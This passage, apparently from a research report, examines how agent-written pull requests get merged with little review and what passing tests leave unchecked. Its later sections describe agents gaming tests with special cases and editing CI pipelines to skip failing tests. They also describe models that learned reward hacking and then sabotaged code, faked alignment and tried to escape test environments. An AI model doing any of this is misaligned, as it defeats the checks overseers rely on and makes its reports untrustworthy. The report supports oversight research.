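Merging more agent-written code may also have a slower and more important effect, which is to leave a team with fewer people who can properly review the next large change. Reviewers who know the files find the deeper problems, and people get to know files partly by writing them. Rahman and colleagues warn of "understanding and ownership debt", which builds up when a team merges code that nobody can explain or take responsibility for. Their survey didn't measure this debt, and they call for research that follows changes after the merge.

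## Agent pull requests merged without review

In public repositories, many agent-written changes are merged with no sign that a second person looked at them. A merge with no recorded review or comment from anyone but the author is a **silent merge**. Researchers can count silent merges in large numbers because GitHub publishes the history of public pull requests, but the count is hard to interpret.

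### What GitHub records about a merge

GitHub records which accounts opened, reviewed and merged each pull request, and when, including for the 922-line one at Bashi AI. It also keeps the comments and records each review's and check's result, time and the version it applied to.

The public history of a pull request doesn't show whether anyone read the code. It doesn't record whether someone opened the diff, how long they spent on it, or whether they discussed it with a colleague in person. Chung and Hassan (2026) point out in *Collaborator or Assistant?* that a 30-second approval and a thorough review look identical in the data. Outsiders usually can't see a project's merge rules either, so they can't tell whether an unreviewed merge broke a rule or the project had no rule requiring review.

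An account also isn't necessarily a person, since an agent can approve and merge changes while logged in as a developer.

### Silent merges in the summer of 2025

Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, examined 26,999 merged pull requests from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars in two existing datasets, AIDev and MOSAIC-3M. They counted a merge as silent if the pull request had no comments or reviews apart from automated messages and its author's own comments. By this measure, 79.27% of the agent pull requests in AIDev and 49.01% of those in MOSAIC-3M merged silently.

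Much of the gap between the two figures probably comes from the mix of agents. OpenAI's Codex produced more than three-quarters of the pull requests in AIDev, but only 11% of the agent pull requests in MOSAIC-3M. It also accounts for 90.2% of the silent merges in AIDev, which implies that about 92% of Codex's merges in AIDev were silent, compared with about 35% for all the other agents together. The 79% figure mainly describes how people used Codex that summer, and it leaves out most of Claude Code's pull requests because AIDev lacked usable file data for nearly all of them.

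MOSAIC-3M also contains human pull requests. People with write access, who can change a repository directly, often skip review, so Soualhi and Suleiman looked separately at 2,232 pull requests from contributors without it. Of these, someone else reviewed 82.7% of the human pull requests and 63.6% of the agent pull requests.

They report this as a 63.7% reduction in the odds of review, which is easy to misread as a 63.7% lower chance. If an event has probability p, its odds are

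p / (1 − p).

The odds of review were about 4.8 (0.827/0.173) for human changes and about 1.7 (0.636/0.364) for agent changes, so the odds for agent changes were about 0.37 times those for human changes. A regression that adjusts for the size of the change, whether it included tests and the project's popularity gives a ratio of 0.363, which means the adjusted odds of review were 63.7% lower for agent changes.

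The probability of review fell much less than the odds did, by 19 percentage points, or just under a quarter of its original value. Odds change faster than probabilities when an event is common, as review is here. The unreviewed share roughly doubled, from 17% to 36%.

A contributor without write access can't merge anything, so someone with access, or a script acting for them, must have accepted each of these changes. That person may have read the code and had nothing to add. The label "without write access" is also less informative for agents than for people, because an agent's account may have no formal connection to a project even when a maintainer gave it the task. In that case, what looks like an outsider's unreviewed change is work that a maintainer requested and then accepted.

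### Newer figures

All of these pull requests date from June and July 2025, more than a year before the study appeared. Later data show different results, although each study defines review differently.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the pull request histories of 2,860 repositories up to February 2026. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-written pull requests.

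Agarwal and colleagues counted a pull request as reviewed if any human took part in the discussion, including the person who had invoked the agent, so silent merges didn't necessarily fall from 79% to 12%. On average across projects, the person who invoked the agent was the only human involved in 40.1% of agent pull requests, while the author was the only human involved in 21.5% of human-written ones. Someone else took part in about 25% of agent pull requests and 48% of human-written ones.

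The comparison reverses if the agent counts as the author. The person who invoked it is then an independent reviewer, and the share of agent pull requests with independent review rises to about 66%, compared with 48% for human ones. Agarwal and colleagues consider both definitions defensible. Which is better depends on what the person who invoked the agent did, and some human comments on agent pull requests look more like instructions than review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared agent and human pull requests in the same repositories and found that 26% of human comments on the agent ones were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on the human ones.

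Data from the same study cast doubt on the idea that people skip review just because an agent wrote the pull request. Of 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev, 61% received no review from a person or an AI. But in repositories with both agent and human authors, a human reviewed about 30% of the agent pull requests and 31% of the human ones. Much of the missing review therefore seems to come from projects that review few pull requests by anyone. The regression by Soualhi and Suleiman adjusts for a project's popularity but doesn't compare changes within the same project, so the gap they found may partly reflect which projects accept agents' work.

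*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) provides the most recent figures, drawn from the public repositories of AI projects at 224 organisations, including well-known AI companies, up to June 2026. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no detectable AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use. Weighting repositories by their number of regular contributors eliminated the gap, which suggests that it comes from projects with many pull requests per contributor.

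| Study | Date of changes | Counted as unreviewed if | Agent or AI-assisted | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soualhi and Suleiman, contributors without write access | June–July 2025 | Nobody else reviewed it | 36% | 17% |
| Duma and colleagues, same repositories | Mostly April–September 2025 | No human reviewed it | 70% | 69% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | February 2026 | No human took part, including the person who invoked the agent | 12% | 14% |
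| Bodkin and colleagues | October 2025–June 2026 | Nobody else formally reviewed it | about 28% | about 20% |

The rows use different projects and definitions, so they don't establish a trend, but they suggest that the 79% figure is a poor guide to current practice.

Reviews can become less thorough even when the review rate holds steady. Bodkin and colleagues found that reviewers left roughly half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, whether or not a change showed signs of AI use. The line count includes automatically generated files, which few people would comment on, so attention may have fallen by less than half. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. More projects could be starting to review agents' work while each reviewer looks less closely.

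Forty-two accounts in the study by Bodkin and colleagues merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, and by 2026 other people reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' changes. The accounts' share of all merges rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The researchers selected them by volume, not AI use, and even in early 2024 only about half of such accounts' changes got a review.

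### Who carries out the merge

In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found that the submitting account also merged the change in 77.51% of merged agent pull requests and 57.63% of merged human ones. They warn that this may limit independent oversight, especially if an agent both writes and merges a change.

Merging one's own change is common, though, and doesn't rule out review, because developers often merge after a colleague has approved. The agent figure also depends heavily on Codex, which produced three-quarters of the merged agent pull requests in the dataset. According to Chung and Hassan, a person's account nearly always made the first commit in Codex's pull requests, so most of these self-merges are probably people accepting code they had asked an agent to write.

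Chung and Hassan also looked for merges that automation had authorised. Among 29,585 completed pull requests, an automated account carried out 54 merges, or 0.24% of all merges. In 33 of the 54, a human had reviewed the change first. The other 21 show no review, but a person may have set up those merges in advance, for example by telling GitHub to merge as soon as the checks passed.

Agents appear to have almost no authority to merge pull requests. But the method classifies accounts, so an agent that uses a person's account counts as that person.

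### Seventy-one approvals at Bashi AI

Manji studied 786 pull requests merged between July and October 2026 at Bashi AI, a London startup. Markers or other evidence link 657 of them to agents. The company handles confidential financial documents and was preparing for a security audit. To show that a second person vouched for each change, it required an approval from an account other than the author's and a passing check before any merge into the main codebase.

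From 3 October to the end of the study two weeks later, all 263 merges into the main codebase, excluding routine bot updates, met this requirement. An engineer's account had approved 192 of them. For the other 71 (27%), the only valid approval was one an agent submitted through the technical lead's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried markers of agent authorship. On GitHub, these merges look like one person approving another person's work. Before October, and on branches the rule didn't cover, some merges went through without the required evidence.

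Agents submitted these approvals as part of the normal workflow. An agent would review an engineer's pull request, confirm that the checks had passed and approve it as the lead, Manji. Sometimes Manji had already decided and the agent only passed on his decision. At other times he told an agent to look for faults and left the decision to it. He kept no record of which approvals he had decided himself, so nobody can now establish who decided on any of the 71. By the end of the study, the changes from 43 of them had reached the live product.

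Not all of the 192 approvals from engineers' accounts mean that a person read the code, either. One of the two engineers told Manji that agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked the findings and made the decision. Asked whether they had read and understood every changed line, this engineer answered 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 and the other answered 4.

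The reviews had substance. From 28 September, reviewers asked for changes on 18 of 344 pull requests. Both engineers said that reviewing mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data. One engineer reran a test that had passed in CI, and it failed in three of five attempts. The same engineer also approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure, but GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both without the fix.

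Manji studied his own firm. He directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and manages the two engineers who answered his questions. The 27% comes from three engineers and a two-week period of enforcement, so it is weak evidence about other companies. The count is more trustworthy because it comes from GitHub's records and saved transcripts, and because it is unflattering to him. An outsider using only GitHub would have classified all 71 changes as reviewed by a second person.

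Counts of silent merges can therefore differ from the number of changes merged unread, because they include changes that someone read without commenting and leave out approved changes that nobody read.

### Whether a silent merge is a rubber stamp

A silent merge is what rubber-stamping would look like on GitHub, but other behaviour would look the same.

The person who directed the agent may have read the code before opening the pull request, in which case GitHub would have no record of the reading. This would fit the pattern for Codex, where a person's account usually opens the request and often merges it soon afterwards. Most of the practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues say they initially trust AI-written changes less than human-written ones, and someone with that attitude might well work this way. But GitHub's record would look the same if the person had read nothing.

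Many changes also need little review. In the study by Soualhi and Suleiman, 25% of the agent pull requests in AIDev and 18% of those in MOSAIC-3M changed only supporting files such as documentation, tests and lists of software versions. The most commonly edited file was the project's introductory page. But even if all these pull requests had merged silently, about 72% of the remaining agent pull requests in AIDev and 38% in MOSAIC-3M would also have merged silently.

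People seem to choose what to review partly by the type of change. Among projects that merged some changes without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their reorganisations of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes had no human review. They interpret this as projects judging which changes are risky. If so, the judgement about tests is questionable, because weaker tests make later checks on the agent's code weaker too.

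Soualhi and Suleiman compared agent pull requests that also changed how the software is built or deployed with others of similar size that changed only the program. In AIDev, the share of silent merges was 43% for the first group and 47% for the second. In MOSAIC-3M the shares were 56% and 43%, although with 80 pairs this difference could be chance. For human authors the share was around 20% in both groups. Build and deployment files can control the automated checks themselves, so silent merges should be much rarer in the first group if people were saving their attention for risky changes. This makes the comparison some of the stronger evidence that people merged agents' changes with too little care.

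Rejections are evidence that people don't accept everything agents produce. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) found that 71% of the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev had been merged. The rate was 83% for Codex but only 43% for GitHub's Copilot. Documentation changes were merged most often (84%) and performance improvements least often (55%).

However, most of the failures had causes other than a reviewer finding a fault in the code. Ehsani and colleagues classified 562 unmerged pull requests by hand, and only 34 went unmerged because the code was incorrect or incomplete. Another 228 had no meaningful human involvement, 142 duplicated other work, and 99 failed a build or an automated check. A team could reject many pull requests for these reasons and still merge the rest unread.

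Even where a human had commented, the reasons for rejection were often unclear. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected agent pull requests with at least one human comment. About 36% were rejected for clear technical failures, 31% for workflow problems such as duplication or inactivity, and 33% for no visible reason. In some of the last group, a reviewer may have read the change, disliked it and closed it without explanation. Of the 364 merged pull requests in the study, 79% showed no sign that a reviewer's feedback or edits had changed the code.

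When people do review AI-generated code, they seem to put some effort into it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. This is consistent with some changes getting a full review and others getting none, but it doesn't show how people decide which changes to review.

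As with permission prompts, acceptance and rejection rates can't show how many bad changes people miss. The studies do indicate that in mid-2025, much agent-written code entered public projects without an independent check by a second person. Some of it was probably approved without real scrutiny, especially where sensitive files were involved, but none of these studies can show how much.

### Evidence that could settle the question

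Researchers could use existing timestamps to estimate a lower limit on the number of agent pull requests merged without adequate review. They would count the merges where the time since the agent's last edit was far too short for the size of the change. If an agent makes its last edit ten minutes before the merge, nobody can have spent more than ten minutes on the final version, which is enough for about 67 lines at the 400 lines an hour assumed for the billing case. The count would need to allow for people who read earlier versions and for tools that rewrite the times of edits. The usual measure, the time between opening and merging, leaves out any reading done before the pull request was opened.

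*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) traces the follow-up fixes to merged agent pull requests. Such data would also help show whether people privately read the pull requests they merged without visible review. If they read them carefully, those changes should need about as many fixes as reviewed changes of the same type and size. But this comparison would be misleading if people review the changes they consider risky, because the reviewed changes would then start out with more defects. A team could avoid this problem by thoroughly reviewing a random sample of changes and recording how many problems its usual process had missed.

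A company could measure the miss rate more directly by planting known faults in a few agent-written changes, much as Anthropic did for permission prompts with a planted command. It would do this with its developers' general consent and remove the faults before release. It could then compare the miss rates of people who review before opening a pull request and people who review on GitHub.

Bodkin and colleagues propose **comprehension audits**, in which an independent auditor chooses a piece of work and the people responsible explain it without help from AI. If they can't, any release that depends on it has to wait. The proposal is aimed at AI companies and illustrated with invented cases, not a trial. In one case, every pull request has a review and every check has passed, but nobody on the team knows that their program can rank an unfinished experiment above finished ones. Someone who had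 merged the code unread would struggle to explain it, unless they studied it after the merge.

Approvals like the 71 at Bashi AI don't establish whether a person made the decision. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use. An approval would then show that a person had made the decision, though they might not have opened the diff.

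## What passing tests leaves unchecked

When an agent's pull request merges without review, automated tests may be the only check on it. Each test covers only the inputs that someone chose. For the billing bug, a test could simulate a payment that times out and assert that the customer pays once. Someone has to write that test, but it can then run on every later change in seconds.

Much of the research on what tests miss uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives an agent a real problem report and the project's code from before the fix. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the result is graded by two sets of tests that the agent can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the other checks that existing features still work.

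Even so, wrong fixes can pass. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, in which the code must give a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, but a password in a settings file might be a number. Twenty-five patches (proposed code changes) from agents left out the conversion to text and still passed, because the tests used only text passwords. When Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests for the whole benchmark, 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%) that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), an earlier study of three systems had put the share of wrong patches among those that passed at 7.8%.

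A patch can also omit a needed change outside the function the agent was asked to fix. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another Django task, in which the tests check a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. The tests never run a second function, which processes web addresses and depends on the first function's output, so a patch can pass without the change the second function needs.

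Security is hard to test for a similar reason. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, give the example of a rule that users can read only their own documents. Testing it properly means trying direct requests, lists, searches, page-by-page browsing and exports. If the tests cover only direct requests, a search that returns other people's documents will pass.

Some problems don't affect the program's behaviour. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new destination.

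Tests also don't normally check whether a change stays within the scope of its task. A billing fix that needlessly reorganises the invoice code can pass every test and still give the next reviewer 600 more lines to read.

Projects often have written rules that tests don't check. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned 823 rules from 12 projects into automatic checks and ran four models on 500 tasks. The agents solved more than 80% of the tasks on average but broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. Many of the rules are minor, such as a limit on the length of a commit's summary line, and human reviewers accepted only 87% of a sample of the automatic checks. About half of the violations happened while the agent was working, for example in how it ran the tests, so a reviewer would need the trace to find them.

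### METR's study of changes that pass

Whether these omissions matter in practice depends on how often a careful reviewer would reject a change that passes its tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026). It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified.

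The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests covering 95 tasks, written by five models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR didn't reveal which patches came from AI, although a maintainer could have guessed from the style or remembered an old patch. For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason.

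The maintainers worked on GitHub and followed their usual standards, with two exceptions. The projects' automated checks couldn't run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human-written changes. METR divided the acceptance rates for AI changes by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

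The two gaps are enough to recover the approximate averages. If t is the share of tasks on which the agent's change passes the tests, and m is the share on which a maintainer would also merge it, then

t − m = 34.9 and t − m / 0.68 = 24.2,

with both shares in percent. This gives the following figures:

| Average across the five models | Raw | Adjusted for the human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | about 58% | about 58% |
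| Passes and a maintainer would merge it | about 23% | about 34% |
| Gap | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |

The pass rate is the same in both columns because all the human-written changes passed the tests.

Suppose a team merges every change that passes the tests. Of every 100 changes it merges, these maintainers would have accepted about 40 and sent back about 60. If people had written the changes, the maintainers would have accepted about 68. The adjusted acceptance rate among passing changes is 40 divided by 68, or about 58%. This rate is relative to human work, so it doesn't mean that 58 of the team's 100 merges would satisfy a maintainer.

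The 68% baseline is also uncertain. It comes from a sample of 47, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margin of error doesn't account for this. At the two ends of that interval, the adjusted gap would be about 15 and 29 points. The tests would overstate how many changes are ready to merge in either case, but the size of the gap is much less certain than its standard error indicates. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer made all the decisions.

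### Why maintainers refused the changes

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. The most serious reason was that the change didn't solve the problem or had bugs. Some changes broke other code. The rest mostly had quality problems, such as verbose code or a style that didn't follow the project's standards.

The mix changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes had problems with their main function. With Claude 4 Opus, many changes that would have failed the tests passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

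When a team merges changes without reading them, a quality problem slows the next engineer down, while a functional bug may reach customers. The average gap includes both kinds of problem, so it isn't an estimate of how many passing changes are broken.

Maintainers also rejected a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged, so METR checked whether strict reviewing explained the refusals. It did this by also counting a change as acceptable if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human-written changes met this lower standard, but agents' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores.

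METR cautions that the study doesn't establish a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, which is weak evidence that the gap between them widened over time. The difference in growth was significant only at the 10% level, and it shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

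The changes were also small, with human-written versions averaging about 17 changed lines, compared with 1,200 in the billing case. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covered 18 tasks whose human-written versions averaged more than 500 lines. It also found that agents' working code was often unusable as it stood, but METR staff did the reviewing and it tested only one model. The gap may be wider for larger changes, because they give an agent more chances to do something that no test covers, but neither study measured how the gap changes with size.

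### Newer models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, and a list of METR's *Notes* through mid-November 2026 includes no repeat of it. The same tasks would now be of limited use in a new study because, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 passed the tests on 97% of them by September 2026. Almost any remaining difference between models would have to come from the maintainers' judgments.

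The closest thing to a repeat of METR's work is a benchmark from the data company Snorkel that scores the same solutions with and without a quality standard. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 62.1% of tasks, but both passed the tests and met the quality standard on only 34.7%. About 44% of its passing solutions therefore fell short on quality, which is close to the 42% implied by METR's adjusted figures. The match may be a coincidence, because the tasks are different and the quality judges were two AI models rather than maintainers.

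FrontierCode, which Cognition built with maintainers of 36 projects, measures more directly whether a change is fit to merge. A solution gets zero if it fails any requirement that a maintainer would insist on. The best model scored 34.3% on the main set of 100 tasks in June 2026. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on a revised version, according to LLM Reference. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the revision also gives zero to runs that found the solution online, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a coding agent. Still, they suggest that newer models write more acceptable code and that much of it would still need revision.

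### Incomplete and exploited proxies

A proxy is *incomplete* if it fails to measure something that matters, so some bad work passes even when nobody is optimizing for the proxy. It is *exploited* when something produces or selects bad work because that work passes.

The gap METR found is mostly evidence that the tests were incomplete. The agents never saw the tests that graded them and had only one attempt, so they couldn't keep editing until those tests passed. Their training may have rewarded passing other tests, which could have taught them to neglect readability. But the gap could exist without any such pressure, because hard-to-read code would have passed the tests no matter who wrote it. The tests were a proxy for thorough review, which was scarce, but it isn't clear that anything optimised against that proxy. The study alone isn't enough to count as a recurrence of the failure predicted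 in 2016.

If the test suite is merely incomplete, adding the missing test helps. For example, one test with a numeric password would have stopped all 25 faulty Django patches. But if agents are optimising against the suite, they may find a way past the new test too, and in some cases they do so deliberately.

### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description never mentioned.

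One task is to make a tool read type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds) when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. A working solution that names the function something else fails with an import error.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI called them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Yet Claude Opus 5 failed only about 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 67 of those 82. It may have remembered details of the original fixes, which OpenAI got models from three companies to reproduce. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter name from Django's release notes that the tests required but the task description didn't give. A good engineer can therefore fail an overly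 strict test that a model passes because it has seen the answer.

METR found much less of this problem. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests and found valid ones for only one of 27 tasks. The sample was small and not random, and OpenAI had asked a different question. It asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, which may be true even if the test has rejected no correct patch in a given sample.

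A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the company had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The flaws included overly strict tests and weak tests. Human reviewers named weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while an automated pipeline with human supervision put this at 4.1%.

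Both errors arise because developers wrote most of these tests to confirm one particular change, with a human reviewer to judge everything else. The tests can depend on details of that change and still miss other ways of getting it wrong.

Adding tests to catch incorrect patches can therefore cause correct ones to be rejected. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues found their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on particular behaviour of the original fix. They revised or removed those tests before counting the 2,184 rejected patches, but the count still relies on the remaining tests not rejecting correct patches.

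At work, a strict test takes up reviewers' time. For example, a correct billing fix might fail an old test that expects the exact wording of an error message. If the agent edits the test instead of restoring the old wording, a reviewer has to work out whether the edit was legitimate.

### When the agent writes its own tests

Tests are stronger evidence when someone other than the code's author writes them. If one agent writes both, the same misunderstanding of the task can end up in both, a problem called **circular verification**. Suppose the billing agent wrongly assumes that the payment provider never retries a request. It writes a fix that depends on this, then tests it with a simulated provider that never retries. The test passes, but customers are still charged twice when the real provider retries.

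Bayes' rule shows how much the pass is worth. If a fix is right with probability p before testing, and the tests pass a share a of right fixes and a share b of wrong ones, then

P(right, given a pass) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

Suppose 80% of an agent's fixes are right and the tests pass 95% of the right ones. If the tests are independent and also pass 20% of the wrong fixes, a pass raises the probability that a fix is right from 80% to 95%. If the tests are based on the agent's misunderstanding, they might pass 90% of the wrong fixes, and a pass would then raise the probability only to 81%.

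Agents sometimes make the same mistake in a program and in the calculations they use to check it. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), agents wrote programs for engineering calculations and checked their own work. In 71 of roughly 250 failed submissions (28.5%), the program and the reference calculations shared an error or an unchecked assumption. In one case, the program passed the agent's tests but failed four of five independent checks. The study classified only failures, so we can't tell from it how often an agent's passing tests are misleading overall.

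Sion and April found a different weakness, in the tests a model writes for its own code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from detailed specifications and wrote tests for them. Every program was correct, so they used 46 deliberately faulty versions to measure the tests. The builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults. Tests from a second copy of the model, which started without the builder's conversation and wrote its first tests before seeing the code, caught 95.4%.

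One fault involved the keys that a payment service uses to recognise a repeated request. The builder had understood the task and correctly tied each key to a user, but hadn't thought to test this. The faulty version tied keys to a login session instead, so logging in again could lead to a second charge. It passed the builder's tests in all five runs.

The advantage of a fresh start came from only a few faults. The second copy did better on 11, the builder did better on one, and they tied on 34. GPT-5.5 in the same role caught no more than the builder did, although one pair of models can't show whether a different provider helps in general. The second copy's tests were also sometimes too strict, and would still have blocked correct software in 8 of 15 runs after the researchers corrected an error in their own testing program.

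An agent's tests of the checks it writes can be circular too. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines 16 agent-written grading programs that imposed conditions the task didn't justify. For eight of them, the agent had tried only solutions that already met those conditions, so the trial runs succeeded and didn't reveal that the program was too strict.

One easy safeguard is to run the agent's new tests on the old code, where a test for a bug fix should fail. FrontierCode requires this. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to speed up slow code, found that the tests in most merged fixes also passed on the unfixed code. Such tests can show that the output hasn't changed, but not that the program got faster. The safeguard doesn't catch misunderstandings shared by the code and its tests. For example, a billing test might fail on the old code because of the timeout bug and still leave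 out the provider's retries.

Some automated checks don't depend on what the agent believes about the task. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists tools that look for known faulty patterns, tools that feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes, and proof checkers. The first two can find a memory error in code that an agent wrote and tested by itself, but they can find a double charge only if someone has stated that customers should pay once.

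### Changes to the checks themselves

An agent can also edit the pipeline, the instructions that determine which tests CI runs and how. If the new instructions skip a folder of tests, the pull request may pass because the tests that would have failed never ran. Soualhi and Suleiman call this a circular verification failure. It requires no bad intent, since an agent might skip the folder because its tests are slow or don't work on the CI machines.

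A study of AIDev data from the summer of 2025 found that about 3.5% of merged agent pull requests changed both the program and a pipeline for testing or deployment. The study didn't measure how many of these edits weakened a check. Many may have been harmless or useful, but passing the edited pipeline doesn't show which ones were. A team can get independent evidence by also running the checks from a copy of the pipeline that the pull request can't change, and by having someone other than the author review the edit.

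## Agents that satisfy the tests without doing the task

Incomplete tests let more wrong code through when an agent aims at the tests instead of the task. Suppose the billing company has a test that checks that the customer pays only once when the payment for order 1001 times out. An agent can pass it by fixing the timeout code or by adding a special case for order 1001. With the special case, real customers will still pay twice when their payments time out.

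The 2016 paper predicted this kind of reward hacking. These cases are a stronger test of the prediction than METR's study of maintainers, because they involve optimisation against the proxy and the study did not.

### Tests as a training reward

A coding model is trained partly by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. The model makes many attempts at a task, and the program runs tests on each one, so no engineer has to read the attempts. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed.

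In simplified form, with P(x) again 1 if attempt x passes the tests and 0 otherwise, a round of training changes the log-probability of attempt x in proportion to

P(x) − p̄,

where p̄ is the share of attempts at the same task that pass. V(x), the thorough reviewer's verdict, doesn't appear, so a shortcut that passes gets exactly as much reinforcement as a correct solution.

Training reinforces rare successes most strongly. If 95% of attempts at an easy task pass, each passing attempt gets a weight of 0.05. If only 5% of attempts at a hard task pass, each passing attempt gets 0.95, or 19 times as much. When the tests are broken, honest attempts fail and training reinforces only shortcuts. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions.

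Such tasks are not unusual. Anthropic reviewed its training tasks in April 2026 and found reward hacking, broken tasks, wrong settings or similar faults in more than 10% of them, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. Two months earlier, it had discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking.

There is also some evidence that training makes models more likely to do what the grader rewards rather than what people want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o3 model beliefs about what people wanted and what the grader rewarded, then tested it where the two conflicted. According to the summary in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), the model favoured what the grader rewarded, and did so more strongly as training progressed.

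### What models learn along with the shortcuts

Learning shortcuts can change a model's behaviour outside the tasks where it learned them. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) took a model before its usual safety training and told it about some shortcuts through invented documents or prompts. They then trained it on a selection of coding tasks from Anthropic's training. The model learned to use the shortcuts, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be well aligned and attempt sabotage when it ran in Claude Code, including sabotage of the study's own code.

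These other behaviours appeared when the model learned the shortcuts, according to Anthropic's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that safety training on ordinary conversations then made the model behave well in conversations but not in programming work.

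Because the researchers supplied hints, the experiment can't show how often a model finds shortcuts by itself. The wider effects also seem to depend on the setup. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at AISI with openly available models and, as the title indicates, found only some of the misbehaviour.

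In August 2026, Anthropic reported a follow-up that trained a model on 80 of its real training environments where it had found or suspected shortcuts. In simulations, the trained model tried to escape from its test environment, attack other systems and change its own reward, which it had not done before the training. But it was no worse than the ordinary model on safety tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. It misbehaved on those tests only when researchers told it to expect a grade and made the grader clearly visible.

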